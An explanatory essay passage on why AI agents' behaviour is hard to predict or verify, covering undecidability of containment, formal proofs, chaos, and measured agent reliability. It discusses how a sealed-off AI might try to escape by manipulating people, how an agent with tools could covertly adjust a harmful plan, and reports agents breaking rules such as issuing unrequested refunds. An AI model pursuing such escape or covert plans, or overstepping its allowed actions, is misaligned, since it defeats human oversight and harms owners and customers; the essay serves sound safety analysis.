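Rice's theorem concerns an algorithm that must judge every program. Fox (2024) stresses in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that it doesn't rule out establishing what a particular program does. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves give an example, which they call the password checker problem. No algorithm can decide, for arbitrary code, whether it accepts exactly one input. But a program that compares its input with one stored word, letter by letter, and accepts only a complete match clearly does accept exactly one input. A bank that needs a login program can choose that one and reject any whose behaviour it can't work out.

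Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has a stated property, has worked in applications such as train scheduling. But they argue that it suits only highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a programming language capable of any computation and take the state of the world as its input.

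The point about the language is weak, because people have proved a great deal about programs written in C, which is as general a language as any. The point about the world is stronger. Proving that a program harms nobody requires a mathematical model of the people and equipment it affects, and that model may be wrong or missing.

Engineers choose each line of a login program as they write it, but they obtain a neural network by training, which searches an enormous number of possible networks for one that scores well. They usually can't explain why the resulting network works. If an agent then writes and runs its own programs, its owner hasn't chosen those either, although the owner could still require a proof before any of them runs.

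Fox thinks that Rice's theorem may not apply to containment. The theorem covers a trait only if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. But one program might briefly store a secret in memory, where an observer could read it, while another produces the same outputs without ever storing the secret. If containment depends on such details, Rice's theorem doesn't show that it is undecidable. Fox is right about the theorem, but a perfect checker is still impossible, because HaltHarm leads to the contradiction without Rice's theorem. One could also build a similar program that leaks a secret only after T stops, provided that T runs without revealing anything. Fox also suspects that containment is undecidable.

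### Systems that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every possible AI. They propose building systems from components that are proven to have a property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

The first desired property is halting, which means that the system eventually stops. One pass through a neural network always stops because it has a fixed number of steps. A language model that writes one token after another might never produce the token that ends its text, so developers cut it off at a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly in a second loop, so it might run forever even though each call stops.

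They would restore it by adding a counter that forces the whole system, after a set number of steps, into a final state that no later input could change. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps, which a computer taking a billion billion steps a second would finish in two weeks. They also want only about 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each one.

A system that always halts produces an output that can be inspected. Melo and colleagues propose that a second program judge each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. A system can be built that always halts and always misbehaves, so halting does not make a system aligned (that is, make it do what its designers intend). Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that halting makes alignment decidable.

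Even the claim about decidability needs a further condition, such as a limit on the length of the input. A program could read a number n, run T on I for n steps and then stop, doing harm only if T finished in that time. This program stops on every input, but a harmful n exists if and only if T halts on I. No algorithm can therefore decide, for all programs of this kind, whether a harmful input exists. Melo and colleagues avoid the problem for neural networks by fixing the input length at L bits, which leaves 2^L inputs to check. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 8 bits per pixel, that is 2^6,272 inputs.

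Halting is also unsuitable for some jobs. A power grid operator does not want the controller to stop for good after two weeks. If the operator restarts it each time with the files from the last run, the restarts form another loop, and a guarantee about each run doesn't extend to the whole series.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita replied that restricting AI to finite, halting systems only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The reply relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about finite structures, which are finite sets of objects with stated relations between them. One example is the complete record of a program's run, which consists of the time steps, the memory cells and what each cell contained at each time.

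Trakhtenbrot showed that no algorithm can decide whether a sentence of first-order logic is true in every finite structure. (First-order logic builds sentences from basic relations with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists".) For any program and input, one can write a sentence describing a complete run, in which the machine starts on that input, each step follows from the last by the program's rules, and the machine eventually stops. If the program stops, the record of its run is a finite structure that fits this description, but if it never stops, no finite structure fits. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the program runs for ever, so an algorithm that could decide whether such sentences are true in every finite structure would solve the halting problem.

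Gumbau Mezquita concedes Melo and colleagues' point for any one finite system, since an exhaustive search will decide whether it is safe, but claims that no algorithm can do this for all finite systems at once. That is correct. The program that reads n is a smaller example, since one can try every case only if there is a largest n.

A certificate for every size may be unnecessary. If an engineer knows that a system will never have more than 10^20 bits of memory, the number of possible systems is finite, so the question is decidable again, though there are far too many systems to check by brute force. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all sentences, so a proof of one particular property can still cover every size, just as Wolfram's proof about the doubling automaton covers blocks of any length.

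Gumbau Mezquita's second argument is about how much computation it takes to check a system of fixed size. In the worst case, this is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists for all such problems. Even a finite system can be too large to search completely, as chess is with its roughly 10^44 positions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that many specifications are easier to check than the worst case.

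### Systems that rewrite themselves

A safety guarantee for an AI that can change its own code may not hold for its next version. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a procedure that takes any program and returns its next version. If the procedure changes some programs from safe to unsafe, or the reverse, but leaves the status of others the same, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status will change. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is itself a property of a program's behaviour.

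One demanding condition is that the procedure must depend only on what a program does, so that two programs with the same behaviour always turn into new versions with the same behaviour. Real self-modification works on code or on a network's weights, so it may not meet this condition.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after the change. This does not follow, as the article's own example shows. In that example, the property is "gives an answer for every input", and the change keeps the answer for input 0 and removes all the others. Every program that had the property loses it, so an algorithm that always predicts the loss is right about every program known to have the property. The only difficulty is finding out which programs had the property before the change.

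For other changes, the conclusion is true. Take a program that reads a number t and answers 1 if T has stopped on I within t steps, and 0 if it hasn't. This program is harmless whatever T and I are. Suppose the change makes it go through those answers for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and do harm when it finds the first 1. As with HaltHarm, the new version does harm exactly when T stops on I, so no algorithm can give the right forecast for every T and I, even with a perfect certificate for the old version.

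So no advance check works for every kind of self-modification, but some safety properties can still be guaranteed for a system that keeps changing. Suppose an agent can rewrite all of its planning code, but its only connection to a chemical plant carries two commands, "open valve A" and "close valve A". However it changes, it will never open valve B, as long as it can't alter the connection or reach the valve another way. Gumbau Mezquita claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety certified permanently, but accepts that restricting the permitted changes can mean the theorem doesn't apply, and treats the restriction as a loss of generality.

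Another option is to require a proof with every new version and to keep the old version running until a fixed checker accepts the proof. Every version in the series then has the property. This delays updates and rules out any safe improvement for which nobody finds a proof.

Gumbau Mezquita also doubts that one AI can supervise another, because a supervisor that understands everything a general system might do must itself be general, so it needs a supervisor too, and so on without end. A proof checker avoids this regress because it doesn't have to understand the system that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that such a checker is a small program that people have verified and that rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense.

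### Programs that come with proofs

Gumbau Mezquita shows that for any test that checks only finitely many inputs, some system passes it and misbehaves on every other input. Wolfram's small Turing machine that adds one correctly up to 62 is a mild example. Gumbau Mezquita extends the result to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a proof works from the program's code and can cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines, as the induction proofs for Wolfram's adding machines do.

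Many such proofs rely on an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose a loop reads characters from a block of memory, starting at a position inside the block. Proving that each pass keeps the position inside the block proves that the loop never reads past the end. The proof works even if nobody can tell whether or when the loop will stop.

In any reliable system of logic, some programs that never do harm cannot be proved safe. If they all could, one could decide whether any program was safe by running it while searching through all possible proofs, since eventually either the program would do harm or a proof would turn up. No such decision method exists. For the same reason, no formula gives an upper limit on the length of the proofs that do exist, which supports Wolfram's expectation that they become arbitrarily long. Developers can avoid such programs,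 but this used to take years of work.

The standard example of formal verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs on a computer can reach) written in 8,700 lines of C. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes CompCert as a realistic, optimising C compiler. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

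AI has reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

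The researchers began with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote proofs of these statements for 239 entry points, the places where the tests call into the libraries, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs cover more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, because an input of that size can have around 500 million bits.

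The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

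The few weeks spent on 123 libraries can't be compared directly with the 20 person-years spent on one kernel. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas most of the new proofs show only that programs do not fail in certain ways. A library can avoid every crash and still return wrong answers. The new guarantees also apply to a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. As OpenNET points out, they don't cover errors caused by several threads running at once, libraries that load during a run, or faulty hardware.

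Some of these restrictions may not last long. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V processors and harder to model.

Making proofs easier to produce does not ensure that the specification is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions has become the bottleneck. In Anthropic's project, for example, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, along with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. The proof does not show that this account matches the real Python, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed 99.95%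 of the time, and the differences were known special cases. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but is not reassured just by hearing that a system has been verified, because verified systems can still have bugs.

The most useful proofs for an agent's owner may be those about the software around the agent. In August 2026 the verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that the seL4 kernel, on the AArch64 family of processors, prevents a program from learning information without authorisation. Earlier proofs had shown that the kernel is correct and that it protects data from unauthorised changes. Under the stated assumptions about hardware and configuration, these guarantees hold for every program that runs on the kernel, including programs for which nobody knows whether they halt. The owner therefore doesn't have to predict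 what an agent will do to know that it can't read another program's files. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof is about one fixed kernel.

### Trained networks

Neural networks are in theory easier to verify than ordinary programs, because a single pass through a network always stops. In many networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive ("on") or zero otherwise ("off"). Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can determine exactly whether it ever exceeds a given limit. But there can be too many cases to check, since a network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 patterns of on and off, as many as the 300-bit computer has states. Melo and colleagues suggest going through the regions that these patterns create instead of the individual inputs, which is a big improvement but can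 still leave far too many regions.

Solvers get further by ruling out large groups of patterns at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 such neurons. Later tools have handled much larger image classifiers, but usually to prove something narrower, for example that no tiny change to a particular picture will change its label. Large language models are much larger still, with many billions of weights.

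Size is only part of what makes a neural network hard to verify. A programmer who writes a loop has a reason to believe it stays within its block of memory, and a proof can use that reason as its invariant. Training produces weights without such reasons, so anyone attempting a proof must discover properties of the network that nobody designed.

A proof also needs a precise specification, which is often missing. The collision-avoidance networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so engineers can state precisely when "no danger" would be bad advice. Nobody has a comparable formula for which grids of pixels show a pedestrian, or which emails are attempts at fraud. A proof about one pass through a language model would also cover only a single token, but an agent's actions depend on thousands of passes and on what its tools return in between.

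## Other reasons behaviour is hard to predict

Irreducibility and undecidability would limit prediction even for someone who knew an agent's code and input exactly. The agent's owner usually faces other difficulties. The agent may be better at its task than the owner, or its software may make random choices. The agent may also act on a physical process in which tiny measurement errors grow into large prediction errors, or deal with people and other agents who react to what it does. These problems have different remedies.

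### Superior skill

A chess beginner who could predict every move of a grandmaster could play like one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applies the same idea to AI. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the actions of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction:

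1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than any person.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition.

Step 2 depends on how the person makes the prediction. Someone with a copy of a chess program can find out its next move by running the copy, without being a strong player. The argument therefore covers only people who predict by unaided thought. Step 3 is also doubtful, because it ignores speed. A person who needs a year to work out what the system decides in a second could eventually make the same decisions but would still be far less capable.

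Even if we accept both steps, they show only that some decisions will be unpredictable. For example, anyone can predict a chess player's move when only one is legal. A system might be superior because of one brilliant decision in a thousand and make ordinary decisions the rest of the time, and the proof doesn't establish how many will be unpredictable. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still make statistical predictions that are better than random.

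Yampolskiy suggests, as a rough rule, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and its observer. Surprise means how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose a spectator thinks a chess program is equally likely to be preparing an attack on either side of the board. If its next move settles which side, that move carries one bit of surprise. The toss of a coin known to be fair carries none, because nobody learns anything about the coin. The rule can't hold everywhere. Most people learn as children how to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a vastly more intelligent opponent could do no better against them than another child could.

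A system also doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them. It may perform worse than they do and still be hard to predict, because it searches among options that people tend to neglect.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. The proof doesn't establish this, because it concerns an agent's exact decisions, not their worst effects. But the worst effects of a very capable agent can still be hard to bound, because it may know facts that its owner doesn't and use them to act in ways the owner never thought to block. How likely this is depends on how well people understand the domain. Chemists are confident that no agent, however capable, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is much less well understood, and people keep finding surprising ways to exploit it. An agent that can only send two commands to a valve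 is therefore easier to bound than one that can also talk to the plant's operator.

Besides narrowing the domain, an owner can ask to see the agent's plan before it acts, because checking a plan is often easier than inventing it. A beginner at chess can confirm a three-move checkmate they would never have found, but can't judge a sacrifice whose benefit comes fifteen moves later. Reviewing plans therefore works best when their benefits appear early.

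### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine a world with greater-than-human intelligence "felt an opaque wall across the future". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes from Vinge the principle that a less intelligent agent can't predict all the decisions of a more intelligent one. But he also thinks that as a program becomes more intelligent, we should become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

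Suppose a spectator can guess a modern chess program's next move half the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing all of its moves in a 40-move game is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. Yet the spectator can be almost certain that the program will beat any human opponent. If a player picks legal moves at random, those moves are at least as hard to guess, and the spectator can be just as certain that the player will lose.

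People can be confident that a strong chess program will win without knowing its moves, because they know its aim and how much better it is than its opponent. Many sequences of moves lead to a win, and the one the program follows depends on what the opponent does. Yampolskiy gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose developers did not know what it would play but could predict that it would try to win, "and win it did". But Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the second, in 1997, by a single point. Before each match, people knew Deep Blue's aim but not how its skill compared with Kasparov's. Similarly, when an agent starts a new kind of work, people often know its aim but not how skilled it will be.

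More skill makes a good result more certain if an agent pursues what people want, even as its methods become stranger to them, but it makes a bad result more certain if the agent's aim is slightly wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, suggested that one could predict a world run by superintelligences from their creators' values. This assumes that the creators will succeed in passing on their values, which is the point most in dispute.

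Knowing that a skilled agent will reach its goal is less reassuring outside chess, where no move hurts anyone and only the result counts. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. For example, we can be quite sure that a skilled agent will free the space on a file server without knowing whose files it will delete.

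### Chance

Developers deliberately make language models somewhat unpredictable. A model assigns a score to every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random, with a token of score z having a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose "compress" scores 2, "delete" scores 1 and every other token scores far lower. At a temperature of 1, the agent writes "compress" 73% of the time and "delete" 27%. At 0.5, the figures are 88% and 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "compress" approaches 100%.

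Small amounts of randomness add up over a long text. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing the most likely token at each step, the chance that it does so 500 times in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Many departures from the most likely token will be harmless changes of wording, but some will lead to different actions.

Random sampling is probably the easiest source of unpredictability to manage. The owner can repeat a task many times and count how often each action occurs, or set the temperature to zero. Rare actions are harder to detect, because a thousand tests will probably miss an action that has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Software can reduce this danger by discarding all but the most likely tokens before each draw.

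A temperature of zero still doesn't guarantee identical runs, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding when it is added to −10^20. The graphics processors that run language models split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can depend on how many other users' requests they are handling at the time. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but if "compress" and "delete" have almost equal scores, they can change which word the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards continues from that word.

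Engineers can make a model's behaviour repeatable by fixing the order of the arithmetic, which usually makes it run more slowly, and by keeping the model, software and hardware the same. Someone who rents access to a model depends on the provider to do this. Repeatable behaviour helps with investigating an accident because the owner can replay what happened. It may also help an attacker, who can rehearse against a copy until a trick works and then expect it to work on the real system.

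### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. One example is a simplified pinball table, without slope or friction, on which a ball bounces between three round discs. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, the ball hits the disc at a point where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the error is at least 2Ld/R, which is 5d.

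So the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If we know the ball's path to within 10^−10 metres, about the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is at least 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so we can't tell whether the ball will hit the next one. If we know the path only to within a tenth of a millimetre, we lose track after four bounces, so measuring a million times more precisely lets us predict only eight more.

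No amount of intelligence changes these figures, because the calculation is simple geometry and the limit is how precisely we can measure the pinball's starting position. This makes chaos quite different from the irreducibility of Rule 30, where we know the starting row exactly but have no shortcut for calculating the later ones.

Chaos mostly enters an agent's behaviour from its environment. An agent that balances an electricity grid, for example, must respond to the weather. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages are more accurate than a detailed model. The grid's owner therefore can't know what the agent will do on a given afternoon next month, but can test it against the whole range of weather the region has had, and against some weather it has not had.

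Measuring again helps more than measuring more precisely, because a new measurement replaces an estimate whose error has had time to grow. Engineers can also keep a process away from conditions where it is most sensitive. AI Impacts notes that city planners do something similar when they try to keep traffic flowing smoothly.

### People and other agents

An agent's actions change what people and other agents do, and their reactions become its next input. Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, whom Yampolskiy quotes, write that some behaviours of complex AI agents show up only in this kind of interaction.

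Agents that follow very simple rules can still behave in surprising ways when they interact. Suppose two online shops sell the same book. One shop's agent always sets its price 2% below its rival's. The other shop has better reviews, so its agent charges 30% more than its rival. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.3, or 1.274, so after ten rounds a $20 book costs about $225. Anyone who knew both rules could have predicted this, but each owner knows only their own. Testing either agent against a shop with fixed prices would have revealed no problem. Similar feedback in automated trading has caused real crashes.

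The number of possible combinations of agents also grows quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so nobody can test every combination, and new agents may arrive after testing ends.

People are even harder to model. According to AI Impacts, chaos among neurons typically magnifies small differences in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. People are still predictable in many ways, such as usually turning up to work. AI Impacts acknowledges that some behaviour doesn't depend on the chaotic parts of the brain, and that chaotic parts can still have regular statistics.

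Some people also adapt on purpose. Traders look for patterns in a market, and the patterns disappear as traders exploit them. Attackers search for the one request in a million on which an agent fails and then send it every time, so a failure rate measured with ordinary users does not predict the rate with hostile ones.

Owners can test agents in groups and include testers who try to cause trouble. They can also slow the feedback. If neither bookshop let its price rise by more than 5% a day, the book would take about 50 days to reach $225, and someone would probably notice. This limit works even if neither shop knows the other's pricing rule.

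### Can an AI foresee the results of its own plans?

Wolfram finds some comfort in unpredictability. If the world keeps producing things that nobody can foresee, an AI with a harmful plan can't foresee them either, and the plan may go wrong.

AI Impacts makes a similar argument from chaos. It argues that an AI could not plan a long, complicated chain of events, because somewhere in the chain an event will depend on a chaotic process that no intelligence can predict. It calls such plans ridiculous when they appear in stories about superintelligence. In one kind of story, an AI that people have sealed off says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which sets off events too complicated for any human to follow and ends with factories building weapons for the AI. Manipulating people by simulating their brains and testing different messages would fail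 for the same reason. There may be a fairly low limit on how persuasive an AI can become, although AI Impacts had not checked this against evidence such as the history of brainwashing.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists, argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. From this they infer that people aided by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, because leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and because intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic world, even if each further increase helps less.

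A stronger reply is that controlling something doesn't require predicting it far ahead. Expert pinball players can't predict the ball's path through a dozen bounces either. They stop it on a flipper and aim for a ramp that returns it to them, so it spends little time among the discs. AI Impacts itself says that an AI could beat them by reacting faster or by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table more skilfully.

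Frequent correction can control even the chaotic part. Suppose a player could nudge the ball after every bounce and remove nine-tenths of the error in its path. The next bounce would multiply the remaining tenth by five, so the error would halve with each bounce until it was about as small as the player's measurements allowed. The player could keep the ball on course for thousands of bounces without being able to predict where an uncorrected ball would go after twelve.

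An agent can correct its mistakes as it goes only if it can see what is happening and act on it in time. This can be as demanding as controlling the weather, which people can influence a little by seeding clouds, but which AI Impacts notes would take new adjustments every day to control. An AI with a permanent connection, several accounts and a shell can keep adjusting, but one that loses contact after sending a single message can't. Each correction is also another action that somebody might notice, so an agent whose plan depends on secrecy has less room to correct mistakes than a chess program does.

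Wolfram's point is therefore a decent reason to doubt elaborate plans that an AI must carry out blind, but a poor reason to worry less about agents with lasting access to tools. It is also no reason to worry less about accidents, because they don't depend on a plan succeeding. An agent can delete the wrong folder simply because something surprised it.

### The Wolfram–Yudkowsky debate

Wolfram and Yudkowsky debated these questions on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in November 2024. According to MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence, mainly because it is hard to give a system the right goals and the system may develop others of its own. Wolfram accepted that there could be risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily come to pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

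They brought up irreducibility within seven minutes and returned to it later, but it was not really what divided them. As in the argument about chess, Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what a superintelligence would do at each step, but he expects a system much more capable than people to get what it aims for. He also expects most possible aims to leave no room for people. He dislikes the phrase "AI risk", and MIRI's notice of the debate (2025) quotes his remark that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

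Wolfram spent much of his discussion with Yudkowsky asking what it means for a machine to want something, and whether to explain its behaviour by its purposes or by its mechanism. The answer matters for prediction. A spectator can be sure that a chess program will win because its makers built it to win. If a trained system has no stable aim, or has many aims that shift with the situation, nobody can infer the result from its skill. That would undermine both Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster and anyone's confidence that a skilled system will do what its owners want.

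Yudkowsky and Wolfram came closest to agreeing when they discussed how training might produce goals that nobody intended. According to New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a blogger's overview, they "manage to find one another by the 4th hour". Wolfram took seriously the idea that a system built from whatever worked in training could end up with odd aims. He did not share Yudkowsky's intuition that a very capable system with odd aims would usually be fatal to people, and wanted a firmer calculation to support it, but by the end he conceded that he could be convinced.

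Neither of them had a way to measure what share of possible aims would be dangerous, or to find out which aims training tends to produce. The share may never have a precise value, because it depends on how one counts aims. Researchers can at least study which aims training produces by experimenting on existing systems.

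## How predictable AI agents have proved to be

An agent that is unpredictable in theory can still behave sensibly and consistently in practice, so its predictability has to be measured. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a team at Princeton University, have published some of the most detailed measurements so far in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 14 language models as agents in the February 2026 version of the paper and 15 in the final version. The 15 models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026.

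The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and can change bookings and issue refunds in a simulated database. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

### Identical runs

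Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so that most of the variation would come from sources such as rounding rather than random sampling.

The consistency score for each task was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Over five runs, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

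*New Paper*, the team's announcement of the February version, gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* later explained that these scores came from a faulty formula, which scored a task zero if its runs differed at all. The old figures still show the share of tasks on which an agent got the same result every time.

With the corrected formula, the scores averaged over the two benchmarks range from 0.55 to 0.87. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, succeeded in 71% of its runs and scored 0.71. Since a task with mixed results scores between 0.04 and 0.36, GPT-5.5 must have had mixed results on roughly 30% to 45% of the tasks. Someone who watched it succeed at a task once could not safely assume that it would succeed at that task again.

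The most accurate agent in the study succeeded in 80% of its runs and scored 0.85 for consistency. With the same 80% chance of success on every task, its expected score would have been only about 0.49. Most of its failures must therefore have fallen on the same tasks each time, so an owner can learn a good deal by trying a task several times before handing it over. The Working Prototype's *build for reliability* adds that developers can debug an agent that always fails on the same tasks, but not one that fails on different tasks in each run.

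Rabanser and colleagues also compared the steps the agents took. GPT-5.5's similarity score between runs was 0.79 for the mix of action types and 0.67 for their order. The other agents show the same pattern. In the file server example, the owner could predict fairly well that the agent will list, compress and delete files, but less well when it will do each. The order can matter a great deal if one of the actions is making a backup.

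### Rewording, faults and confidence

To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had another model rewrite each instruction as a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations, typos and missing words but the same meaning. Accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by the original accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its successes. The losses were larger on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question may run an entirely different web search, whereas an airline request allows only a few sensible sequences of actions.

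The agents seemed to cope much better with technical faults, but this result is weaker than it looks because most of the faults never reached them. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls run into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, and most agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. In the published pseudocode, however, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent, or about 2% of all calls.

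An agent that fails often can still be useful if it warns users of likely failures. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. They checked calibration, meaning whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination, meaning whether successes get higher confidence than failures. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

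The measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random confidence would score 0.5, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying its wrong answers. It also scored 0.81 on a combined measure, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result (counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0). An agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks and answered "80%" after every one would have scored 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. The owner of the most accurate agent would therefore do better to use its average success rate than the confidence it reports.

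### Severity and progress

To assess how severe failures were, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, check the record of each run for broken rules, such as a change to a booking that the customer had not requested. The agents broke a rule in 1% to 33% of tasks, and the six agents with the highest overall reliability did so in 1% to 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench.

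Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the scores on the tracker look worse. A low-severity violation scores 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and ten of the 15 agents average 0.5 or more. These averages are based on few violations and on one model's judgement, so they may not be very accurate. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster.

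That overall score, an average of consistency, predictability and robustness, rose much less than accuracy over the two years. Accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the agents, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task. Reliability also varies with the task, and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall score of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other.

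The design of the score explains part of this flat trend. Some of the oldest models were already close to the maximum for robustness, and an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent, which succeeded 17% of the time, scored 0.80 for consistency of results, more than GPT-5.5. Weak agents therefore start with a respectable reliability score and have little room to improve. The strongest agents' mixed results and poor warning signals don't depend on this choice of scale, so they are better evidence that capability alone has not made agents dependable. Models released since May 2026 may do better, as may the same models on other tasks or with different software around them.

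### What a clean record allows

Each agent made 130 runs on τ-bench, which is enough to estimate how often it gets a refund wrong but not how often it does something disastrous. A system with a long record of no failures can still fail surprisingly often later. Wolfram's small machines that pass dozens of tests before failing are an example.

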